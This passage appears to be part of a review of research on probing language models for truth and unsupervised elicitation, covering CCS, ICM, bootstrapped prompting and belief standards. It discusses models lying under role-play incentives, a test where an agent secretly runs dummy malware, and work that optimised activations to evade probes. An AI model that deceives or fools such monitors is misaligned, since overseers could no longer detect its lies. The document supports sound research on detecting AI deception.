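| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

The role-playing result covers only the 104 answers that one researcher judged to be clearly truthful or clearly lies. The model usually lied when the scenario gave it a reason to and was otherwise honest, so a probe could succeed by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. Only six answers were honest despite an incentive. TTPD classified 82% of these correctly on average, which is encouraging, but six answers are too few to rule out that it detects the incentive.

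A probe can misclassify statements because its threshold is wrong, even when its direction is good. TTPD misclassified roughly 200 statements about cities, almost all of them false, although t_G separated the true and false ones perfectly.

### What contrast pairs can separate

The formula also shows which contrast pairs isolate truth. The table gives the difference between the two halves of a pair after subtracting μ_i from each half.

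| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| "in France" minus "not in France" | 2t_G |
| "in France" minus "in Italy" | 2(t_G + t_P) |
| "not in Italy" minus "not in France" | 2(t_G − t_P) |
| "in France" minus "not in Italy" | 2t_P |

Pairing a statement with its negation cancels t_P. A probe trained on pairs of affirmative statements about different countries can still fail on negations, as a supervised probe can, because t_P does not cancel in those pairs.

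In the last row, both statements are true, but only one would be true without "not". t_P tracks this difference, since τp is 1 exactly when the statement without "not" is true. The second of the three directions that Schouten and Bloem found for statements about cities tracks the same feature.

But common belief also reverses with negation, so these pairs can't separate it from truth. Even when such pairs isolate t_G in principle, CCS may not find it reliably. When Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on this kind of pair, its accuracy on new topics had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training samples, compared with 0.4 for difference in means.

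### Layers

Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. They measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Layer | General direction t_G | Polarity-sensitive direction t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

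In later layers, t_G dominates and t_P weakens. The two directions happen to be about equally strong in layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied.

These figures fit the formula for the probe's score. In layer 7, t_P is stronger, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should label negated ones backwards, and it does. In later layers, t_G is stronger and the probe transfers to negated statements. The formula also explains a pattern Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions from false to true for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and eventually aligned. According to the formula, these directions are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and the angle between them changes in this way as t_G becomes stronger than t_P.

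Probes from early layers separate true from false affirmative statements, which all have the same polarity, so Poulis and colleagues can't be quite right that these probes mainly capture polarity. More likely, the early layers represent whether the city belongs to the country, and later layers combine this with "not". Mallen and colleagues recommended early layers to avoid following a model's false output, but if this explanation is right, a probe from too early a layer may read the model's knowledge before the model has computed what the statement claims.

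### Tasks and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take more steps to check. In one task, the model has to judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Others use arithmetic with one, two or three operations. In layer 25, probes trained on simple city statements transferred well to negations and to two facts joined by "and", but much less well to counting. A probe trained on the five-city task had an AUROC of 0.82 on new examples, whereas one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the count is correct, but not along the direction that works for shorter lists. (A model can check a list of two without counting.)

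Probes trained on arithmetic statements with one operation did much worse on statements with two, and worse still on three. The drop may have little to do with how the model represents truth. If a model can't evaluate "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" in a single pass, there is no correct judgement for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they can't tell how often this caused the probes' errors.

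The direction also depends on the task given in the prompt. When a simple factual statement appeared between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", the best direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Probes for differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results, so the punctuation doesn't explain the change.

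Two probes at right angles can still read the same information, but probes trained without instructions also became much less accurate in some layers when the prompt asked for a judgement. One possible reason is that the model is then preparing an answer, so a probe can succeed by reading that answer. However, instructions improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without an instruction and 1.0 with one.

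### Preceding context

A 2025 study by Schouten, Bloem, Markov and Vossen, summarised by Poulis and colleagues, showed that a premise placed before a statement can also shift a probe's assessment of it. Whether this is a fault depends on what the probe should measure. After "In this novel, Paris is the capital of Italy", a reader would accept "Paris is in Italy" as true in the novel without changing any belief about the real city. A model also needs to track what is true in the novel to continue the text. A probe whose output changes with the premise may therefore be detecting a real feature of the model, "true according to this text", which can differ from what the model would accept without the premise. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with a biased character had the same ambiguity.

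### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether models still separate true from false statements when the wording is unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, inserted negations, and changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity,

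PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_(i−1))),

where u_1 to u_N are the tokens of the statement. If a model assigns every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and with 1/10 it is 10. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often the statement's phrases occur in those data.

Most robustness tests train a probe on ordinary statements and apply it to altered ones. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe on each altered version, so a low score can't result from training only on the original wording. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

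On simple true and false statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 but lost accuracy as perplexity rose. The model's own judgements, measured by the probability it gave to "true" after six solved examples, got worse faster, with a standardised slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a correct answer to the usual wording doesn't guarantee a robust representation.

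Some of the changes may have removed information rather than only changing its form. A typo in a name can make a statement hard to identify, and machine translation can change its meaning. Translation lowered the scores sharply without raising perplexity, whereas Bürger and colleagues found that their probes were only a few points less accurate in German. A native speaker had checked the German translations, which may explain part of the difference.

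### A general representation or a partial probe

A probe trained on one kind of statement may fail on another because the model has no representation of truth that covers both, or because the probe has mixed that representation with something else. For negation, the second explanation is better supported. The same activations contain a direction that separates true from false for both plain and negated statements, and adding negated statements to the training data is enough to find it.

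Haller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Negation didn't reduce the accuracy of their non-linear probe after retraining, so they attribute the earlier failures to the probes, not to the models' representations. But accuracy after retraining can't show that plain and negated statements share a truth direction. If the direction for negated statements were the exact reverse of the one for plain statements, a new probe would learn the reversed direction and be just as accurate. Better evidence comes from fitting one direction and testing it on statements unlike its training data. Bürger and colleagues did this with comparisons of numbers, which TTPD classified with 98% to 99% accuracy even though its training data included no such comparisons.

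Probes may do worse after rewording because the model no longer recognises what a badly misspelled statement is about, which would leave even a perfect probe with no belief to detect. The model's own judgements declined faster, which suggests that this was at least part of the cause. Haller and colleagues' results are therefore mainly about how robust a model's knowledge is, and they leave open whether the remaining knowledge lies along one direction.

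Counting is harder to reconcile with a single direction, because a probe trained on a similar task misses relevant information that the activations contain. More varied training might help. Poulis and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. They also cite Ying and colleagues (2026), who propose that truth representations range from general to specific and that transfer between empirical, logical and fictional truth is limited. If so, a model could have a general truth direction alongside narrower ones, and a probe trained on one task would use whichever combination predicts its labels.

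The way models learn also gives a reason to expect some general truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which helped it predict the rest of the text. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If models represent truth because it helps them predict text, that would favour a feature shared across topics, but only for statements the model can evaluate. The feature might also track how reliable a text is as much as what the model itself takes to be true.

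## Harder tests: competing features, one-sided data and unanswerable questions

Most of the experiments so far used convenient data. Truth was usually one of the most prominent differences between the examples, about half the statements were true, and every question had a definite answer. Someone searching an AI system's logs for misbehaviour could not count on any of this. For example, nearly all the logs might be harmless, and they would differ in many ways unrelated to harm.

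In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and colleagues (February 2026) built data sets that lack these conveniences. They tested unsupervised probes, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and prompting methods that grew out of an approach that looks for a consistent set of answers instead of a direction in the activations.

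### Searching for labels that fit together

That approach comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who called their method internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM doesn't read activations. It labels every example in a data set "true" or "false" and looks for the labelling in which a pretrained model can best predict each label from all the others. The score of a labelled data set D is

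U(D) = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

Here x_i is an example and y_i is its proposed label. To get each probability, the researchers put the other examples and their labels in the prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α is a weight that starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

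1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table gives the scores of four labellings, using invented probabilities. I(D) counts each contradictory pair in both orders.

| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | I(D) | U(D) |
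|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.40 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

Among the consistent labellings, the sensible one wins. Because the claims contain the word "harmless", a model that knows the word will prefer it to its exact opposite, so ICM has less trouble with signs than CCS. But calling everything true scores higher still, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. The search therefore repairs contradictions as it goes:

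1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), then return to step 2.

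The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a probability of 61% at T = 10 and less than 1% at T = 1. The high starting temperature lets it escape from poor early labels.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on other labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
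|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is a solution to a school mathematics problem correct?) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer correct or a misconception?) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca (which response is better?) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators' labels) |

The blog task matters most here because people scored only 60% on it, so ICM brought out an ability that its human supervisors lacked. Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, a reward model scored this assistant about as highly as one trained with human labels, though higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

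ICM fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing, as they expected. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes the same condition for moral judgements.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer a persona's values, on the grounds that someone's position on one issue constrains their positions on related ones. If so, a search for the model's beliefs can find a highly coherent set of labels that expresses a persona's view instead of the model's.

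### Coherent and likely

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. To compute the joint probability, they have the model answer the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in view, and multiply the probabilities of the answers. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others. This can hide a difference, as an example with two related claims and invented probabilities shows.

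| Labels of the two claims | Joint probability | Probability of each label, given the other |
|---|---|---|
| both false | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| both true | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| one true, one false (each way) | 0.005 | 0.05 or less |

The model assigns "both false" ten times the probability of "both true". But given either label, it predicts that the other will match, so ICM's score hardly distinguishes the two labellings. Qiu and colleagues connect this to a worry in philosophy that beliefs which support each other may be circular.

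Their main theorem covers methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and that penalise answers which are improbable under some prior distribution. It shows that the best guarantee of accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior. That helps explain ICM's success, because the pretraining data already contains the missing supervision. But on questions that people usually get wrong, the pretraining text may favour a coherent mistake.

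### What simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of ICM account for its performance. They tested bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels some examples and the researchers put those labelled examples into a new prompt for labelling others. After a few rounds, the final labelled examples go into the prompt for the test questions.

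Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones, depending on the data set. Bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of it when the researchers also removed contradictions between rounds. Much of the benefit on these benchmarks therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like, which prompts without examples don't do.

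The post also raises doubts about two of ICM's results:

- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule uses the correct labels. It requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when both are correct or both are incorrect. If a model is sure that one answer is wrong, the rule can settle several others, so the accuracy of 90.9% isn't fully unsupervised.
- Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Alpaca result with the published code. The accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

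ICM is also slow because every check of a new label involves all the existing ones. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, therefore used bootstrapping instead of ICM.

### Features that compete with truth

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for competing features and one-sided mathematics data, Llama 3.1 70B for unanswerable questions, and both models for shell commands. Both are pretrained models that were not further trained as assistants. Besides CCS and PCA on contrast differences, they tested an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained on simple, labelled number comparisons such as "fifty is larger than thirty".

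The researchers used correct labels to choose each unsupervised probe's sign, and they chose the layer where CCS did best on the ordinary mathematics problems. These choices gave the probes an advantage they wouldn't have in use, so poor scores are more informative than good ones.

In the mathematics test, the model sees a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and has to judge which is correct. The researchers added a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution:

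| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's stated answer agrees with the solution | more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | less than 2 points |

The professor's opinion has an effect similar to Alice's in Farquhar and colleagues' prompts, but here the effect also appears with prompting and with a probe trained on labels. Normalising within clusters, which had helped with Alice, made no appreciable difference. The accuracies alone don't show why the methods did worse. A professor's word is usually good evidence, so the model may have changed its own judgement of the solutions, in which case even a probe that tracked that judgement perfectly would lose accuracy.

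In a more natural test, Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, selected so that political leaning and factual correctness were unrelated. They used one prompt to ask whether a statement was left-wing and another to ask whether it was factually correct. With the first prompt, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. The same was true with the second prompt, except for ensembles built from PCA directions.

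The easy-to-hard probe made the same mistake, although its training data contained no political statements. Training on labels from an easy task therefore doesn't ensure that a probe ignores a competing feature on a hard one. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not encode whether many of these statements are accurate, which would leave political leaning as the only clear signal.

Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Changing the question often had too little effect in these tests, although it is the obvious way to steer a method without labels.

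### Training data from one side

Subtracting averages removes truth entirely if every training question has the same correct answer, and weakens it if most of them do. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and a share q of the claims in the training set is correct. A "yes" text is true when its claim is correct, so the average of this entry over the "yes" texts is

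q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

Subtracting this average leaves 2 − 2q for correct claims and −2q for incorrect ones, with a variance of 4q(1 − q).

| Share of correct claims | Correct claim after subtraction | Incorrect claim after subtraction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | none in the data | 0 |
| 0% | none in the data | 0 | 0 |

When 99% of the examples have the same label, truth has only 4% of the variance it has in balanced data, so almost any other feature can outweigh it. One-sided data also causes errors at the classification threshold. After the means are subtracted, the contrast differences average zero over the training set, and so do a linear probe's scores. If all the training examples are safe, a probe with a threshold of zero will still classify some as unsafe, unless every score is exactly zero. AUROC doesn't reflect this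 error because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

The experiments only partly agree with the formula. When every solution in the mathematics training set was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. But when every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that wrong solutions vary more. Some contain a small slip and others are nonsense, so the model may represent some as more clearly false than others, and subtraction would not remove that variation. If so, the result may not hold for data in which all the incorrect examples are wrong in the same way.

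The shell-command test is closer to a real safety task. Each example is a series of ten commands by GPT-4o mini, which was either completing a task honestly or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. The model being probed judges whether the commands look suspicious. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sets.

When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was trained on comparisons of numbers and never used the command data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with balanced training data reached 0.75.

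The unsupervised methods did badly even with balanced data. The accompanying blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length. A probe could also gain some accuracy by detecting the style of a weaker model, which wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. Even the moderate scores may therefore be too high.

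### Questions without a definite answer

A useful probe should also indicate when a model has no answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low ones for incorrect solutions, and scores in between for the value judgements. Their measure of relative confidence is

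½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, P is the set for the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both groups have equal weight, so the measure is the share of that variance that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions. The table shows three invented cases.

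| Correct and incorrect solutions | Liberal and conservative claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 97% |
| 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 | 50% |
| 4 and 2 | −2 and −4 | 5% |

The AUROC on mathematics is 1 in all three cases, so it can't reveal the problem. In the second case the probe is as confident about politics as about mathematics, and in the third it mainly separates the two subjects.

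All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. CCS mostly learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting classified the mathematics well but ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe trained to output 0.5 for political claims came much closer to the intended pattern, so the activations contained the information needed to produce it.

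Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two very different subjects is unrealistic and made it easy for a method to sort examples by their source. The test also treats uncertainty as the right output for a value judgement. That makes sense for a probe of factual truth, but if a model consistently favours liberal positions, a probe that reads the model's opinions should perhaps be confident about value judgements. The result is more worrying for Burns's proposal to distinguish a model's belief from human opinion by how confident each is on questions that people can't answer. If a probe's confidence can reflect the subject of a question, that comparison could mislead.

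### Ensembles and mixed training

Canavan and colleagues hoped that several imperfect probes together might do better than one. They built ensembles of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the first principal components of the contrast differences, and weighted them in two ways:

- **By consensus.** Each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise, so that probes with opposite signs don't cancel out.
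- **By accuracy on an easy task.** Each probe gets a weight proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], using the AUROC on comparisons of numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

They also tried mixed training, which trains a single probe with the CCS loss on unlabelled hard questions and with labels on easy ones. The unlabelled questions should make the probe relevant to the hard task, and the labels should make it less likely to track competing features.

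These methods sometimes beat the others, but none did so reliably. Only ensembles of PCA directions followed factual correctness on the PolitiFact statements when the prompt specified it, but they failed to avoid toxicity on the news comments. Giving the probes in an ensemble equal variance, to keep high-variance directions from dominating, lowered accuracy in the test with the professor.

The study didn't test richer consistency conditions than those of CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds such conditions. It pairs safe statements with harmful negated versions, appends "Yes" and "No" to each, and checks whether the four resulting probabilities change consistently when the meaning is reversed. This could detect a probe that ignores "not", but not one that tracks the professor's opinion, because that opinion also reverses when the statement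 is negated.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) drops the consistency condition. Its probe is modelled on the concealed information test, in which an examiner looks for signs that a suspect recognises the one relevant item in a list. The probe contrasts the correct option of a question with the distractors and outputs the option the model recognises. According to the paper, this requires no truth label. Shifting activations along the recognition direction changed the model's answers, while shifting them along a comparable direction for the output did not, which suggests that the model uses what the probe reads. But the paper also cites work in which researchers optimised a model's activations to evade probes until the probes detected no harmful cases.

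### Failures that nobody would notice

The researchers found all of these failures because they had correct labels for the test questions. In use, a probe that tracks political leaning would produce confident scores and could have a low CCS loss, so its users might notice nothing unusual, particularly if they had first checked the method on school mathematics, where it worked. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could assemble a labelled test set for that, so users might discover that a probe was bad only after a serious incident.

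Repairs can fail in the same way. For one-sided data, the researchers suggest using a weak classifier, such as plain prompting, to estimate which examples are positive, and then resampling to balance the training set. But if the classifier responds to a competing feature, the new training set will be balanced on that feature instead of truth. The researchers recommend that developers test new methods on data with the difficulties they expect in use. Their own data sets don't cover cases where a model deliberately interferes with the probe.

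## What would show that a probe reads a model's belief

Someone who can't label the questions of interest needs another reason to trust a probe. CCS relies on the idea that a probe's outputs are probably the model's beliefs if they obey the consistency rules for beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that consistency can't single out truth, however many rules a probe obeys.

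### Rules that other properties also obey

Farquhar and colleagues' theorems concern a single rule, which relates a statement to its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument covers all the rules of probability. These require, for example, that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, and that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Consider the property "true according to most people", and suppose there are only three people, each with consistent opinions.

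| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Share who believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | 2/3 |
| not A | false | false | true | 1/3 |
| B | true | false | true | 2/3 |
| A and B | true | false | false | 1/3 |
| A or B | true | true | true | 1 |

The last column obeys both rules, since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and 2/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 + 1. An average of consistent opinions always obeys the rules of probability. A probe that outputs the share of people who believe a statement would therefore pass every consistency test, even where most people are wrong.

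In a group of three people, most may accept A and most may accept B, while only Ann accepts "A and B". A probe that outputs the majority's verdict as a plain yes or no would pass the CCS test, but it would fail a stricter test under which a probe that accepts both A and B must also accept "A and B". Levinstein and Herrmann agree that extra rules exclude some properties, but say that these rules don't come close to isolating truth.

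One of their examples, "true and commonly believed", works less well because CCS compares a statement with its negation. They point out that the probabilities of this property and its opposite add up to 1, but the probabilities that a statement and its negation each have the property may not. If a statement is true and few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for this property would output 0 for both and have a high consistency loss.

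They also trained CCS on LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations. The loss was very low, at most 0.013 in the runs they report in detail, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, in effect no better than guessing. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it, even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation. These probes had a hidden layer, which may have helped them use differences that remained after the subtraction.

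### Whether a language model can have beliefs

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs for a probe to find. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words and so makes no judgements about what is true.

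Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments rest on a confusion between a system's goal and the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but beliefs about companies help her make one. Likewise, a model trained only to predict text might predict it better by keeping track of what is true. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. They also cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, or in which an organism does better without learning from its environment at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

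A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the model's internal states aren't about the world. A feature might separate sentences that fit the training text from sentences that don't. Even if this happened to separate true sentences from false ones, the feature might not represent any state of affairs, in which case it would not be "truth-apt", meaning capable of being true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim to have answered this objection. They suggest identifying the hidden variables that a model uses to predict text, then asking whether these amount to a model of the world.

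There is some evidence that models have internal variables that can be right or wrong about something. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) cites Othello-GPT, a network that was trained on moves from the board game Othello and internally represents the state of the board. That representation is right when it matches the actual board. It is less clear what a representation would have to match for a statement like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

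### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe is right about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test accuracy by training a probe on some well-established facts and checking it on others. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as false fails this test. But well-established facts are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that detects either of those properties instead of truth would pass too. People often disagree about the answers to questions that would separate these properties from truth, which makes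 those questions hard to label.

A further test would check degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest telling the model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, and that someone draws one at random. The probe should then give "The ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4. CCS isn't suited to this, because its loss is lower for extreme values. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, however confident the model is.

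Coherence covers paraphrases and compound sentences as well as negations. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and "A and B" should never score higher than "A". Researchers can test coherence without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. As the example of the three people shows, a probe can pass all these tests by tracking what people believe.

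Uniformity means the same probe works on every subject. To test this, researchers can train a probe on statements about cities, then apply it to statements about numbers or people without changing its direction, threshold or sign. If the direction has to be reversed for one subject, the probe fails. A probe that passes could still be tracking what people commonly believe rather than what the model believes, since people have opinions on most subjects.

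Failing the uniformity standard is ambiguous too, because a model might track truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because a representation that varies unpredictably would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. They expect the standard to become easier to meet as methods improve. For example, a rule that predicts which layer to read for a complex sentence could restore uniformity where a probe on a single layer fails.

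Personas provide a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested did badly, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the persona alone. As with Farquhar and colleagues' biased character, though, a probe that follows the persona's beliefs has failed only if it was supposed to read the underlying model's beliefs.

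### What it means for a model to use a representation

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the need for the fourth standard with the example of an uncle who gives stock tips. He is always wrong, so his nephew reverses every tip and predicts the market perfectly. The nephew gets all his information from the uncle, but his predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks according to his own forecasts. A supervised probe can likewise turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

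Adding a direction to the activations tests for this. Researchers replace an activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α is the strength of the shift, then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the output depends on a weighted sum uᵀh, the shift changes that sum by αuᵀv. The effect therefore depends on how well v lines up with what later layers read.

A probe can classify statements accurately using a direction that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1), every false one has (−1, −1), and later layers read only the first entry. A probe along (0, 1) classifies every statement correctly, but adding any multiple of (0, 1) to the activation leaves the output unchanged. A convincing test shifts activations along the probe's direction and compares the effect with that of shifts along random directions, since a large enough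 shift in almost any direction will change a real model's output.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed whether a model called a statement true. Herrmann and Levinstein want evidence that such interventions also affect the model's decisions. In one of their examples, the prompt describes a rainy day and offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become more likely to pick the newspaper. A direction that affects only whether the model says "true" or "false" would fail this test.

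Whether a model uses what a probe reads is harder to test than the other standards, because the model's output also depends on its aims. A model can use the same true belief to inform or to mislead. Common belief is a problem here too, because knowing what people believe helps a model trained to predict what they write. The test therefore needs situations in which truth and common belief would lead to different decisions.

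### Inference-time intervention

An early attempt to change a model's answers in this way came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. The attention step in each layer consists of several "heads" that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B, using questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then shifted the heads with the most accurate probes each time the model generated a token:

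z′ = z + ασv.

Here z is a head's output, v is its truth direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along v. In their main setting they shifted 48 heads. The table compares several choices of direction, each at its best strength. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether the answers were truthful and informative.

| Direction | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
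| No shift | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| CCS | 34.7% | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 45.1% | 42.3% |

The second score penalises a model that avoids falsehoods by replying "I have no comment". Dividing it by the first score gives the informativeness, which was about 97% without a shift and 94% with a shift along the difference in means, so most of the gain didn't come from declining to answer.

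Shifting activations along the difference in means raised truthfulness by 13.5 points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction, so it clearly affected something relevant to the answers. Shifting them along the probe's own weights raised truthfulness by less than 5 points. The difference-in-means shift also improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other datasets by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

A direction for a cautious or scholarly style could also help a model avoid the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. More than half of the answers were still untruthful after the activations were shifted.

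### Errors that a probe detects and steering doesn't correct

Roy, Misra and colleagues got a much more negative result in *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026). They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict from the activations whether each answer would be wrong. They then took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. On each model, they tried adding six multiples of this difference at one layer, just before the model began to answer. None of the 42 combinations of model and multiple corrected any wrong answers.

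The probes weren't very accurate either, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did, by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. The probe's main advantage was that it could be read before the model produced any output.

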